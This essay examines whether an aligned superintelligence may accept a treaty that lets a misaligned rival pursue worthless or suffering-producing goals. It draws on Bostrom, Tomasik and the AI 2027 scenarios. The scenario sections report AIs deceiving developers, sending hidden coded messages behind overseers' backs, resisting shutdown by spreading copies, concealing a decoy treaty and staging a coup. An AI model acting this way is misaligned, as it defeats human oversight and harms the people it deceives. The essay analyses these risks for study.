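# Worthless and harmful goals in a compromise with a misaligned superintelligence

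## What is the question, and where does it arise?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would vastly outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. This standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A chess computer does not qualify because it excels at only one thing, and a corporation does not qualify because, although it can do things no single person could, it is not integrated the way a single mind is.

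Suppose that two superintelligent AIs exist, and that one acts on human values while the other does not. If the second (the rival) is strong enough, the first (the aligned AI) has to fight it or bargain with it. A bargain would probably mean dividing up the planets, stars and galaxies within reach, with each side free to do as it likes in its own part. The rival could fill its share with something that people find worthless, such as paperclips, or with something they would find terrible, such as suffering. Agreeing to the paperclips seems to involve only a loss of resources, while agreeing to the suffering seems to involve guilt as well, but it is not obvious how far that contrast holds.

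### Why intelligence need not bring human values

Alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned AI has ended up with other goals. Alignment is difficult because developers train a large neural network on text and feedback and then watch how it behaves, rather than writing its goals in code. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI development up to about 2030, points out that a company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but cannot check whether the training worked. A model that behaves well may have absorbed the principles, or it may be following them for now because that serves some other goal. It may also have learned them only for the kinds of situation that came up in training, and will act differently in new ones.

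The standard example of where this could lead is the paperclip maximizer. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Nobody wanted this outcome, but a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The thought experiment doesn't depend on expecting paperclips in particular. It uses a trivial goal to test the intuition that such a clever mind would surely notice that paperclips are pointless.

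In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom answered that it need not. The paper's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. The thesis depends heavily on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Such skill helps an agent reach whatever goal it has, so it would be as useful to an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on an island as to one whose goal was to cure diseases.

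Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. His indifference may well be irrational, but it would not stop him from planning well.

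The thesis has exceptions, most of them minor. A very simple mind may be unable to hold very complex goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, and it leaves open which goals a real training process would tend to produce. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from it only that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that the system will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

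*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume a complete separation between intelligence and values. In living things the two develop together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems a fair objection to paperclip scenarios, but it has less force against misalignment in general, because an AI whose values grew out of its training could still end up with values far from human ones. If anything, the objection is a reason to expect a misaligned AI's goals to reflect how developers trained it.

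The second thesis of Bostrom's 2012 paper, instrumental convergence, helps to explain why a rival with an odd goal would be a problem for other agents. Agents with very different final goals have reason to want many of the same means. Nearly all of them do better if they continue to exist and nobody changes their goals. Matter and energy are also useful for nearly any goal, so an agent that wants to collect paperclips and one that wants to protect human civilisation could want the same galaxies.

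### Linear and bounded value

How much value is lost by giving up a galaxy depends on how value grows with resources, and moral views differ widely on this. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, so beyond some point extra resources add almost nothing.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from a research organisation, contains a striking example of the linear kind. There are about 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect. If value is linear, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. (This assumes that the other galaxies would not otherwise go to extremely good ends.)

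To illustrate bounded value, the essay offers a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction if the gamble fails. On a linear view the gamble is far better, because 0.001% of 20 billion galaxies is 200,000 galaxies, against one solar system. Somebody who finds that fanatical and takes the guarantee has a reason to think of value as bounded. On that view, the solar system already supplies a good part of the possible value, and the rest is not worth a bet at those odds. Bostrom's 2003 paper makes a similar point about individuals. If the benefits of superintelligence are vast enough, even a tiny share would give a person a very long and very good life, and the exact distribution may matter less than making sure that everybody gets something.

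When value is bounded, some deals seem to require very little sacrifice. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines a society in which most people have common-sense ideals and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The first group takes the Milky Way, the second takes every other accessible galaxy, and both get a future close to the best they could have hoped for. Two groups with linear values can't divide the galaxies this way, because every galaxy one gains is one the other loses, and a single use of a galaxy is unlikely to serve both well. They may still prefer a treaty to a war, but neither gets nearly everything it wants.

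The ceiling is less reassuring than it first appears, though. If it applies to the value of the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that value is, in practice, roughly linear in what humanity adds. A view can also put goods and bads on separate scales, each with its own curve, so a person who holds it may care little about losing a billion galaxies but still care a lot about what happens inside them. In Forethought's model of such a view, devoting as little as one part in 10²² of all resources to bad things would keep the future below half the value of the best feasible one.

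### Two scenarios that end in a treaty

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, has published two scenarios in which an aligned AI makes a deal of this kind. The first, *AI 2027*, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. In one of its two endings, "slowdown", OpenBrain discovers that its best model has been deceiving its developers, shuts it down, and starts again from a model whose written reasoning people can read. By April 2028 this work has produced Safer-4, which is superintelligent and, in the story, aligned. DeepCent, under pressure not to fall further behind, adopts a quick alignment method that seems promising to everyone present, and ends up with DeepCent-2, which is misaligned.

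In July 2028 DeepCent-2 goes behind the backs of its Chinese overseers and contacts Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned, in a form it could deny if word got back, perhaps through coded phrases in its public writing. It does not care about China. It wants to accumulate power, computing capacity and certain kinds of information, similar to the information that helped it solve tasks in training, and to pursue interesting research tasks forever while it colonises the stars for resources. Safer-4 replies that its own training succeeded, and that it hopes one day to fill the universe with utopian worlds for Americans and their allies. (That is a narrower clientele than humanity, and worth remembering when the word "aligned" comes up.)

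The two then divide space roughly according to power. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no percentages for this split, and write that the process looks more like a game-theoretic calculation than a negotiation. DeepCent-2 barely cares about Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do more or less what it wants there. The overthrow of the Chinese government is also part of the deal, in exchange for an extra few percent of resources.

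Neither AI trusts the other, so together they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the terms. It is built to put upholding the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. The two AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with the new ones under international monitoring. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home. Bostrom described a similar mechanism in a 2012 paper, in which agents that can change their own goals, and let others verify the change, could use that ability to enforce deals, but here the agents put the commitment into a third party instead of into themselves.

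The public sees only a decoy, an ordinary-looking peace treaty that requires the same chips. Safer-4 tells the White House the truth. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing the decoy story, and around 2030 a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years removes the Chinese government. The other ending of *AI 2027*, the "race" ending, also has an AI called Consensus-1, but that one is a compromise between two misaligned AIs, involving no aligned party, and it kills nearly everyone.

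The second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts from a weak spot in *AI 2027*, where the deceptive model, Agent-4, lets OpenBrain shut it down. In the new scenario, Agent-4 resists. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies with the leading Chinese model (later named Deep-2), and spreads its code across the world so that governments wary of American dominance can run it. By December 2027 the two misaligned AIs control conventional and biological weapons. They contact Elara-3, the aligned American model, and offer to leave Earth alone if it agrees to divide the rest of the universe.

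Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3's rivals get more than their strength warrants, since they would probably lose an all-out war. They can ask for this much because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller share to a chance of losing everything. Another Consensus-1 enforces the terms, behind a public arms-control treaty. The special chips take nearly a year to make, and for the first few months the parties must use cruder methods, including switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity.

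Humanity settles its galaxies and does very well there, but it is "forever foreclosed from three-fourths of its potential". That fraction measures potential in proportion to space, as a linear view would. On some bounded views, the loss would be close to nothing.

Both works are scenarios, not evidence that deals like these will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of theirs as guesswork, say that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and stress that it is a forecast, not a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo said the second scenario's rush from upheaval to grand treaty felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. That scenario's author thought it equally plausible that the deal would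 collapse into world war, and followed the branch where it holds largely because that branch was easier to model.

The resemblance between the two endings should not count for much either. The second scenario's author took Consensus-1 from the first after trying endings without it and endings in which it enforced a different treaty, and could not say whether the similarity reflected reality or a lack of imagination. The scenarios do, however, provide a detailed treaty, with parties, terms and an enforcer, on which to test a moral question.

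The two scenarios cover worthless goals but not harmful ones. DeepCent-2 wants research tasks and the resources to pursue them. Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave to terraform planets for "their own alien pursuits", which the AI Futures Project does not specify. These AIs are dangerous to people who stand in their way, but neither scenario gives them a harmful goal, one whose fulfilment would itself be worse than leaving the matter and energy unused. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, though, the finished world contains bioengineered human-like creatures, to humans "what corgis are to wolves", who sit in office-like rooms all day and excitedly approve of everything on their screens, because that satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. It is hard to say whether this is merely worthless or something worse.

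Suppose DeepCent-2 wanted to run simulations of people in pain forever, throughout its share of space, instead of doing research forever. Would the slowdown treaty still be acceptable, with the same split and the same chips? Consensus-1, which Safer-4 helped to design, would be protecting DeepCent-2's right to run those simulations.

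## When is a goal worthless, and when is it harmful?

A goal is harmful if, by human values, fulfilling it is worse than leaving the matter and energy unused, and worthless if fulfilling it is no better and no worse. Simulations of people in pain would leave DeepCent-2's galaxies worse than if nobody had ever touched them, but at first sight its research would not.

### Why the comparison needs a baseline

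To find out whether the rival adds something bad to the universe or only fails to add something good, one has to compare its use of a galaxy with leaving that galaxy unused. Two other comparisons don't separate these cases properly. Compared with the utopia that an aligned AI would have built, a galaxy of paperclips and a galaxy of torture are both enormous losses that differ only in degree. Compared with a war that kills everybody on Earth, both might look tolerable if they are far enough away.

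Telling a worthless goal from a harmful one requires a zero point, which a ranking of outcomes doesn't provide. A person can rank utopia above paperclips, and paperclips above torture, without having decided where good ends and bad begins. For individual lives, a natural zero point is never existing. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses a simplified count in which a mostly happy life is worth +1, a mostly unhappy life −1, and no life 0. On this count, if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, it would have been better if nobody had existed. By the same reasoning, an unused galaxy counts as 0.

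People seem to regard some states as having negative value. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were judging imagined conditions that they had not necessarily experienced, but some people in such conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal.

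In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) drew a similar line between worthless and harmful futures. He defined a hyperexistential risk as the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wanted designers to stay far away from any AI that might do this. On this scale, the paperclip universe has zero value, and anything below it is a fate worse than death.

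Yudkowsky's zero is lower than the value of unused matter, though, because it includes the death of every human being. Under a treaty that spares Earth, the rival can get its paperclips without killing anyone, so the comparison no longer includes those deaths. Suppose a rival leaves humanity alone but torments a few thousand minds on one distant planet. That is far better than killing everyone, so it isn't a hyperexistential catastrophe, but the rival's goal is still harmful because the planet would be better empty.

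### How the line moves with the ethical view

People's values differ, and some of these differences affect whether a goal counts as worthless or harmful. Classical utilitarians add up happiness and suffering on a single, symmetrical scale. As Sotala and Gloor put it, 10²⁰ happy lives may be as good as 10²⁰ miserable ones are bad. On this view, a lifeless heap of paperclips is worth zero, and a populated territory is harmful only if the misery in it outweighs the happiness. A classical utilitarian could accept astronomical numbers of suffering minds if even more happy ones could not exist without them.

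Views that give special weight to suffering draw the line between worthless and harmful goals elsewhere. Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so a galaxy with a trillion happy minds and one in agony is worse than an empty galaxy. Others, following an idea found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, believe that happiness matters only as the absence of suffering, so an empty galaxy is as good as a galaxy can get. This complicates the bargain because even the aligned AI's share has negative value if it contains any suffering. Someone with such a view might prefer that distant space be used for paperclips rather than people.

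Rights-based theories need not add up welfare across minds. On these theories, if a mind suffers enormously and has no way out, somebody has violated its rights, no matter how happy other minds are.

On a third group of views, the AI's goals may be worth about as much as human ones. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asks readers to imagine a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who take satisfaction in each paperclip. He doesn't think one person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is much worthier, taken alone, than an AI's desire for a paperclip. In both cases, a utilitarian cares that somebody gets what they want and perhaps enjoys it. For a preference utilitarian, who counts satisfied preferences, the AI may not even need to be conscious for its desires to count. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for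 Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik describes a related position, which he doesn't hold, that gives equal weight to any values some actual agent has. Someone who held it would have no preference between the AI's future and a human one, but would prefer either to a future that nobody wanted.

On views that value satisfying preferences, almost no goal is strictly worthless, because somebody wants it. But a goal can still be bad overall. A rival that wants to torture people would satisfy its own preferences by doing so, but frustrate those of all its victims. Whether the total is negative depends on how the view weighs one vast mind against trillions of small ones. Most people would consider a theory defective if it counted the torture as good overall just because the torturer's mind was large enough.

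On some views, things other than minds' welfare matter. A commenter on Barnett's post suggested "created complexity" as a value that doesn't depend on species, giving art and trillions of diverse computing entities as examples. Identical paperclips would score close to zero, and DeepCent-2's endless research would probably score well. But an intricate system of torture would probably score well too, which is a reason to doubt that complexity is all that matters.

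People who value untouched nature would move the line between worthless and harmful goals in the opposite direction. Barnett points out that most people want to preserve wild habitats, even where utilitarians would prefer to intervene. If that attitude extends to lifeless planets, then dismantling one to make paperclips is a harm in itself, even if it hurts no one. An unused galaxy might also contain alien animals, or aliens who would one day have built something wonderful, and a paperclip maximizer would destroy them.

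People disagree about whether wild animals count for or against leaving a planet alone. Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering has an example in which Anthony persuades Briana to care about animals. She notices how much misery exists in the wild and starts campaigning to get rid of wilderness, which horrifies him. Anthony and Briana would disagree about whether paving over a living planet was harmful, though both would be arguing out of concern for animals.

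### Is the paperclip example unfair?

This suggests that paperclips are a loaded example. *Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) discusses how to treat agents whose values differ from ours, and a reader called Slimepriestess objected to its use of paperclips. Slimepriestess called them a kind of anti-art, like tyres or bank statements, which makes alien values look empty or worse, when real alien values might resemble an unfamiliar kind of music. Mozart might have hated techno and still recognised its makers as musicians. Similarly, someone with no interest in stamps can find a stamp collection beautiful. If an AI made things it found amazing, Slimepriestess expected to see some human values reflected in them, even if they were almost incomprehensible.

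Barnett argues that the paperclip maximizer is a "stereotyped image" and a poor guide to the systems people are likely to build. Developers will probably train those systems largely on human data, so even misaligned ones are likely to learn human concepts of what is valuable. Their preferences may end up close to human ones without matching them.

The objection works against anyone who treats paperclips as a forecast. It doesn't show that a goal can't be worthless, and Bostrom's original example required only that a worthless goal be possible. The objection also seems a bit optimistic about goals close to human values. A goal built from distorted human concepts could be worse than paperclips, because it would involve things that can suffer.

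Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, suggests in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* that comparing AIs to corporations is as accurate as comparing them to children. He thinks the comparison to children is why many people feel humanity should be glad for its AI descendants whatever they choose to do. We can picture AIs spreading through the universe as automated children making their strange equivalent of art, or as an automated PepsiCo pursuing its strange equivalent of profit.

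Christiano separates the question of whether an AI's welfare matters, so that mistreating it would be wrong, from the question of whether people should be happy for it to get what it wants. People who sympathize with an AI tend to confuse the two. A conscious PepsiCo, for example, might deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to control a universe. He worries that developers will be able to make AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who raised the second question would look like a monster.

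Even so, he believes that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His test is whether he would rather give the AI control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9, which is far above the line between worthless and harmful. His best candidate is a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation and has a history much like ours. One of his reasons is the golden rule, since we would want them to take the same chance on us if our positions were reversed. Forced to guess, he estimated that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover 25% of the expected value humanity would lose by building them. He added that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. He would still much prefer an aligned AI, because it leaves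 people free to decide later.

Some readers thought Christiano conceded too much, and others thought he conceded too little. One replied that a good successor is an AI that shares enough of our values, whether or not anybody designed it to, and that Christiano had therefore only found a roundabout form of alignment. Another said that even paperclips were "not really that bad", since human civilisation would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe.

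Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs than Christiano is, and two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah, replied to his post. Greenblatt argued that Barnett focused on the wrong source of value. If AIs happen to enjoy their work, their contentment is a side effect, and a computer devoted to producing good experiences could create far more value with the same hardware. Greenblatt therefore argued that what matters most is who will try to create such experiences on purpose.

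Shah offered a toy model of why humans would be more likely than an unaligned AI to share your values. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, that humans hold a thousand of them, including yours, and that an unaligned AI holds a random selection. An aligned AI would then give your values a weight of one in a thousand, while an unaligned AI would on average give them one in a million. Barnett answered that future generations of humans will have different values too, and people don't usually treat that as a catastrophe. Shah was somewhat worried about this too, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with an AI.

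The toy model assumes a lot, especially that the AI's values are drawn at random, which Barnett denies. Greenblatt's point is harder to rebut, and it applies to bad things as well as good. An AI that wants suffering will produce much more of it per galaxy than an AI that merely fails to avoid it.

### Three sources of harm

The source of the suffering therefore matters. The worst case is a rival that wants suffering for its own sake. The standard example is a sign flip, in which an AI minimises what its designers meant it to maximise. Reducing Suffering describes the result as galaxies full of torment and, by definition, the worst achievable outcome. The AI would use all available matter to make things bad, so the suffering would be as dense as physics allows.

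A harmful goal could also be a distorted version of something good. In an example that Reducing Suffering calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and it makes brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The AI's goal is to create those particular minds, and their suffering is a side effect. The suffering would be much less dense than after a sign flip, since nobody has optimised for it, but there could still be an astronomical amount.

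The bioengineered office creatures in the race ending of *AI 2027* are a distortion of this kind, though possibly a harmless one. If they are as content as they look, a classical utilitarian has to say their lives have positive value. Someone who thinks a good life needs freedom or truth may say their lives have negative value.

Suffering can also be a by-product of an efficient way to get something else, in which case the rival neither wants nor minds it. One way to tell the three cases apart is to imagine offering the rival an equally efficient but painless way to get everything else it wants. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to refuse. The sign-flipped AI would refuse because it wants the pain. The maker of misconfigured minds might also refuse, if the minds it insists on can't exist without the illness.

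### How a paperclip maximizer could cause suffering

The distinction between worthless and harmful goals might not matter in practice, because the by-products of pursuing a worthless goal could make it as bad as a harmful one. The literature describes two main ways this could happen.

The first is suffering subroutines. A subroutine is a part of a program that performs one task, and a suffering subroutine is a component of a larger system that can itself suffer. An AI that wants to turn a planet into paperclips first has to build robots to mine the ore, programs to plan the factories, and virtual scientists to study the local chemistry. Some of these would need to avoid damage and notice when things were going wrong, which animals do partly through pain. Sotala and Gloor argue that pain may be the simplest solution, since evolution arrived at it, and that a superintelligence could adopt it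 for its workers if it was also the most efficient one. Humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to an AI in sole control, so empathy might not stop it from doing this.

The workers might not get much pleasure in exchange. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions push an animal towards a specific response, such as flight, while positive ones encourage open-ended play and exploration that build its abilities over time. An AI running a command economy might want workers that respond correctly to danger, and have little use for workers that develop themselves. It could end up with a population that feels fear and distress but hardly any joy. Tomasik adds that removing physical pain might not be enough, because a robot that doesn't mind losing its head could still be anguished at failing in its task.

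The second way is mind crime, a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The reference entry *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as "the mistreatment of morally relevant computational processes". Bostrom's main example is an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, puts them into different situations to study their psychology, and then destroys them. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains how this could happen even if the AI doesn't plan to create people. To predict a man called Fred, an AI might run a detailed model of him, and a good enough model of a person will be a person, even if it isn't Fred. If Fred might be unhappy, the AI may run thousands or millions of unhappy versions, then delete those that don't fit the evidence.

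Yudkowsky lists further routes, including models of alien civilisations and parts of the AI's own software that turn out to be persons. The number of victims has no obvious limit, since one AI could run many models of each individual. But a superintelligence able to model people in such detail might also be able to predict them by some shortcut. Yudkowsky thinks a shortcut could still involve enough of a mind to matter.

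Tomasik tried to quantify this by comparing a typical rogue AI with one that carries out roughly human wishes. He used arbitrary units in which suffering is negative, and he acknowledged that he made the numbers up. The totals in the last row are sums of his figures.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
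| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | – | −3.2 |
| Sadists with access to computers | – | −15 |
| Enlarging the physical universe, if that is possible | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The difference between −210 and −228 isn't meaningful. The list of sources is more useful than the totals, and it suggests that by-product suffering isn't unique to misaligned AIs. Human values are complicated and need a lot of computing, so suffering could go unnoticed in many parts of a human future. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines* suggests that a posthuman utopia might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies of paperclip factories would. The table leaves out happiness, which a human future would presumably have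 much more of.

There are also reasons to expect less suffering from a paperclip maximizer. Setting up a factory on an unfamiliar planet takes flexible intelligence, but running it may not. Tomasik imagines a fixed process with few accidents, no hunger and no conflict, or perhaps simple nanotechnology with no factories at all. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might eliminate consciousness altogether. In humans, consciousness accompanies novel tasks that need attention, and little would be novel to a mind that had mastered everything. Finished paperclips are inert, so most of the harm could end when construction does.

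Tomasik doubts that any computer smaller than a planet could simulate the planet's physics exactly, so an AI that wanted to replay the evolution of life would have to use coarser models. No one knows how coarse those models would have to be to avoid creating beings that suffer.

These reassurances depend on the goal being simple. Tomasik makes an exception for AIs with computationally complex goals, and DeepCent-2 seems to be one. Endless research involves novel problems, constant computing and probably a great many experiments. On this evidence, DeepCent-2's share of space would be more worrying than a paperclip maximizer's, even though research sounds like a much nicer goal.

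All of this depends on which processes can suffer. The simpler a suffering mind can be, the more of them an indifferent AI will create by accident. If suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of model of oneself, there may be few. Barnett argues that consciousness is unlikely to be rare, because it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. He offers this as a reason to expect value in unaligned AIs, but if minds become conscious that easily, the frightened mining robots and the discarded models of Fred are probably conscious too.

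### When is a territory worse than empty?

Suppose a paperclip maximizer controls one star, and a small fraction *f* of its computing runs minds whose lives are mostly suffering. The rest runs no minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds if all its energy went into running them. If each miserable life counts as −1, as in their simple count, and nothing else counts, the territory is worth −*f* × 10²⁵, which is worse than empty space for any *f* greater than zero. If *f* is one part in a trillion, the star supports ten trillion suffering minds, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

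The threshold can rise above zero only if the territory also contains something good. If a fraction *g* of the computing runs contented minds, such as Barnett's satisfied paperclip makers, and it takes *w* contented lives to balance one miserable one, the territory is worse than empty when *f* is greater than *g*/*w*. Suppose *g* is 1%. If one contented life balances one miserable life, as classical utilitarians might say, the threshold is also 1%. If it takes a hundred contented lives, the threshold falls to 0.01%. If no number is enough, the threshold returns to zero, and a single miserable mind makes the whole territory worse than empty.

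So we may know that a future is worse than empty and still know very little about how bad it is. Suppose the paperclip maximizer creates no contented minds and uses one part in a trillion of its computing for misery. If the aligned AI had filled the same star's computers with happy minds, it would have created 10²⁵ of them. On a linear view with equal weights, the harm is only a trillionth of the good that humanity gave up. On the view that puts goods and bads on separate scales, devoting one part in 10²² of all resources to bads is enough to spoil the future. A rival that used a trillionth of its computing for misery across a quarter of space would exceed that limit billions of times over.

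Even if we are uncertain whether a rival's subroutines are conscious, the expected value of its goal is unlikely to be exactly zero. If there is a 1% chance that the subroutines suffer, and they use a ten-thousandth of the rival's computing, the expected fraction of its computing that involves suffering is one in a million. Almost any rival that does a lot of computing will have a somewhat positive or negative expected value, because the goods and bads are very unlikely to cancel exactly.

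"Worthless" describes what a rival wants, but not everything it does to get it. Two AIs could both want only paperclips. One might make them with mindless chemistry, while the other used robots that felt fear and simulated the evolution of life on a billion planets to find out whether anyone was coming to stop it. Their goals would be equally worthless, but the second AI would make its galaxies worse than empty ones because of the suffering it caused.

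## How could a misaligned AI come to want something harmful?

A careless choice of goal is enough to explain why an AI would maximize paperclips. It is harder to explain why an AI would want suffering, or want minds that happen to suffer, because such a goal has to describe minds in some detail. Most explanations of how an AI would get such a goal begin with developers trying to give it good values.

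### Near misses

A near miss is an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds and produces something worse than a complete failure would. Brian Tomasik argues on Reducing Suffering that human values occupy a tiny part of the space of possible values, so if developers ignore them, the AI will almost certainly end up with a goal far from them, such as making paperclips. Alignment work brings the AI's likely goals closer to human ones, which makes both success and a near miss more likely. An AI that narrowly misses may fill space with creatures similar to the ones people sympathise with, and such creatures can suffer.

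In SignFlip, Tomasik's toy example, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values as a utility function V, which gives every outcome a score. People tell the AI to maximise V, but then a cosmic ray hits its memory and turns V into −V. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, and points out that error-correcting memory would protect against cosmic rays. Human mistakes worry him a little more, because he remembers college physics problems where he got everything right except a minus sign. Developers could guard against such mistakes with sanity checks, or by having several teams specify the values independently.

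He also gives an example of a reversed instruction. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email that looked like a security warning from Google, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it. The staffer who replied meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and told Podesta to change his password. That mistake helped the attackers get into the account, whereas a reply full of gibberish would have done no harm.

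A sign flip would produce much denser suffering than MisconfiguredMinds, Tomasik's case of happy minds built slightly wrong. An AI that wanted suffering would search for the process that produced the most agony per unit of energy, and leave out everything else. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds builds complete minds, with memories, senses and probably some good experiences, and causes their mental illness by accident.

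In some near misses, people make things worse by spreading their own values. The more precisely humanity has specified V, the more precisely a sign-flipped AI can minimise it. Persuading most people to care about insects also makes it more likely that a sign-flipped AI will torment ants and cockroaches. MisconfiguredMinds may have the same problem. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by this crude measure an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person should then consider a universe of unhappy cows worse than one of unhappy people.

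Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. Near-miss risk is practically zero if nobody does any alignment research, because nobody is trying to give the AI human values, and zero if the research is perfect, because the AI gets those values right. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research reduces it only if the field is already past the peak. DeepCent-2's hasty alignment in *AI 2027* sounds a lot like the middle of the curve, although the scenario gives the AI a fairly harmless goal.

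The curve leaves out the benefits of alignment and every other source of suffering, so it isn't an argument for doing less alignment research. Tomasik thinks it would be more useful to study how to avoid near misses in particular.

### One chance in a million

The benefit of giving an AI concern for suffering depends on how much suffering there would otherwise be. For illustration, Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain about a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, M. Let *p* be the probability of a sign flip. If the AI has no concern for suffering, the expected amount of suffering is M/1,000,000. If it has a concern that prevents all suffering unless the sign flips, the expected amount is *p* × M. Adding the concern therefore increases expected suffering whenever *p* is greater than one in a million.

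The threshold is so low because an AI could add far more suffering than there is to remove. By contrast, if a paperclip maximizer's goal flipped sign, the universe would lose only the few paperclips it would have had anyway.

The calculation counts only suffering, and somebody who also values happiness will get a very different answer. Suppose the best possible future is worth +1, the sign-flipped future −1 and a universe of paperclips 0. Suppose also that an attempt to give the AI human values leads to the sign-flipped future with probability *p* and otherwise to the best one. The attempt is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive for any *p* below one half. If the sign-flipped future is a thousand times as bad as the best one is good, the threshold falls to about one in a thousand. It is close to one in a million only on views that give suffering overwhelming weight.

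Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects this concern is quite positive among people who can research such problems, but he is less sure that anybody should write it explicitly into an AI.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses would cause more suffering than paperclip maximizers, which could cause a lot of it as a by-product. An AI that makes misconfigured minds may have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate them if that was useful. A near-miss AI might also have a distorted idea of consciousness and create far fewer minds that can suffer than an aligned AI would. SignFlip and similar cases are the exception, because they could be so terrible that near misses are the most dangerous category even if sign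 flips are very unlikely. Tomasik doesn't think he knows enough to hold a firm view.

Tomasik thinks a superintelligence would eventually notice the mistake and understand what its designers had intended, but it might not care. Human values drift between generations too, and some people have believed that most of humanity deserves eternal torture. Still, people have similar brains and instincts, and it is hard to imagine most of them wanting as much suffering as physics allows. A badly designed AI wouldn't have those similarities to limit what it wants.

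### Keeping the worst outcomes out of the design

Under Yudkowsky's principle of separation from hyperexistential risk, the distance between two AI designs is the size of the change that would turn one into the other. An AI that maximises V is very close to one that maximises −V, so Yudkowsky would consider it too dangerous to build, even if V were exactly right, unless its designers were sure they knew how to make it follow V. Such an AI also knows which outcome is worst by its own values. If it isn't immune to extortion, other agents have a reason to threaten it with that outcome, because no other threat would be as effective.

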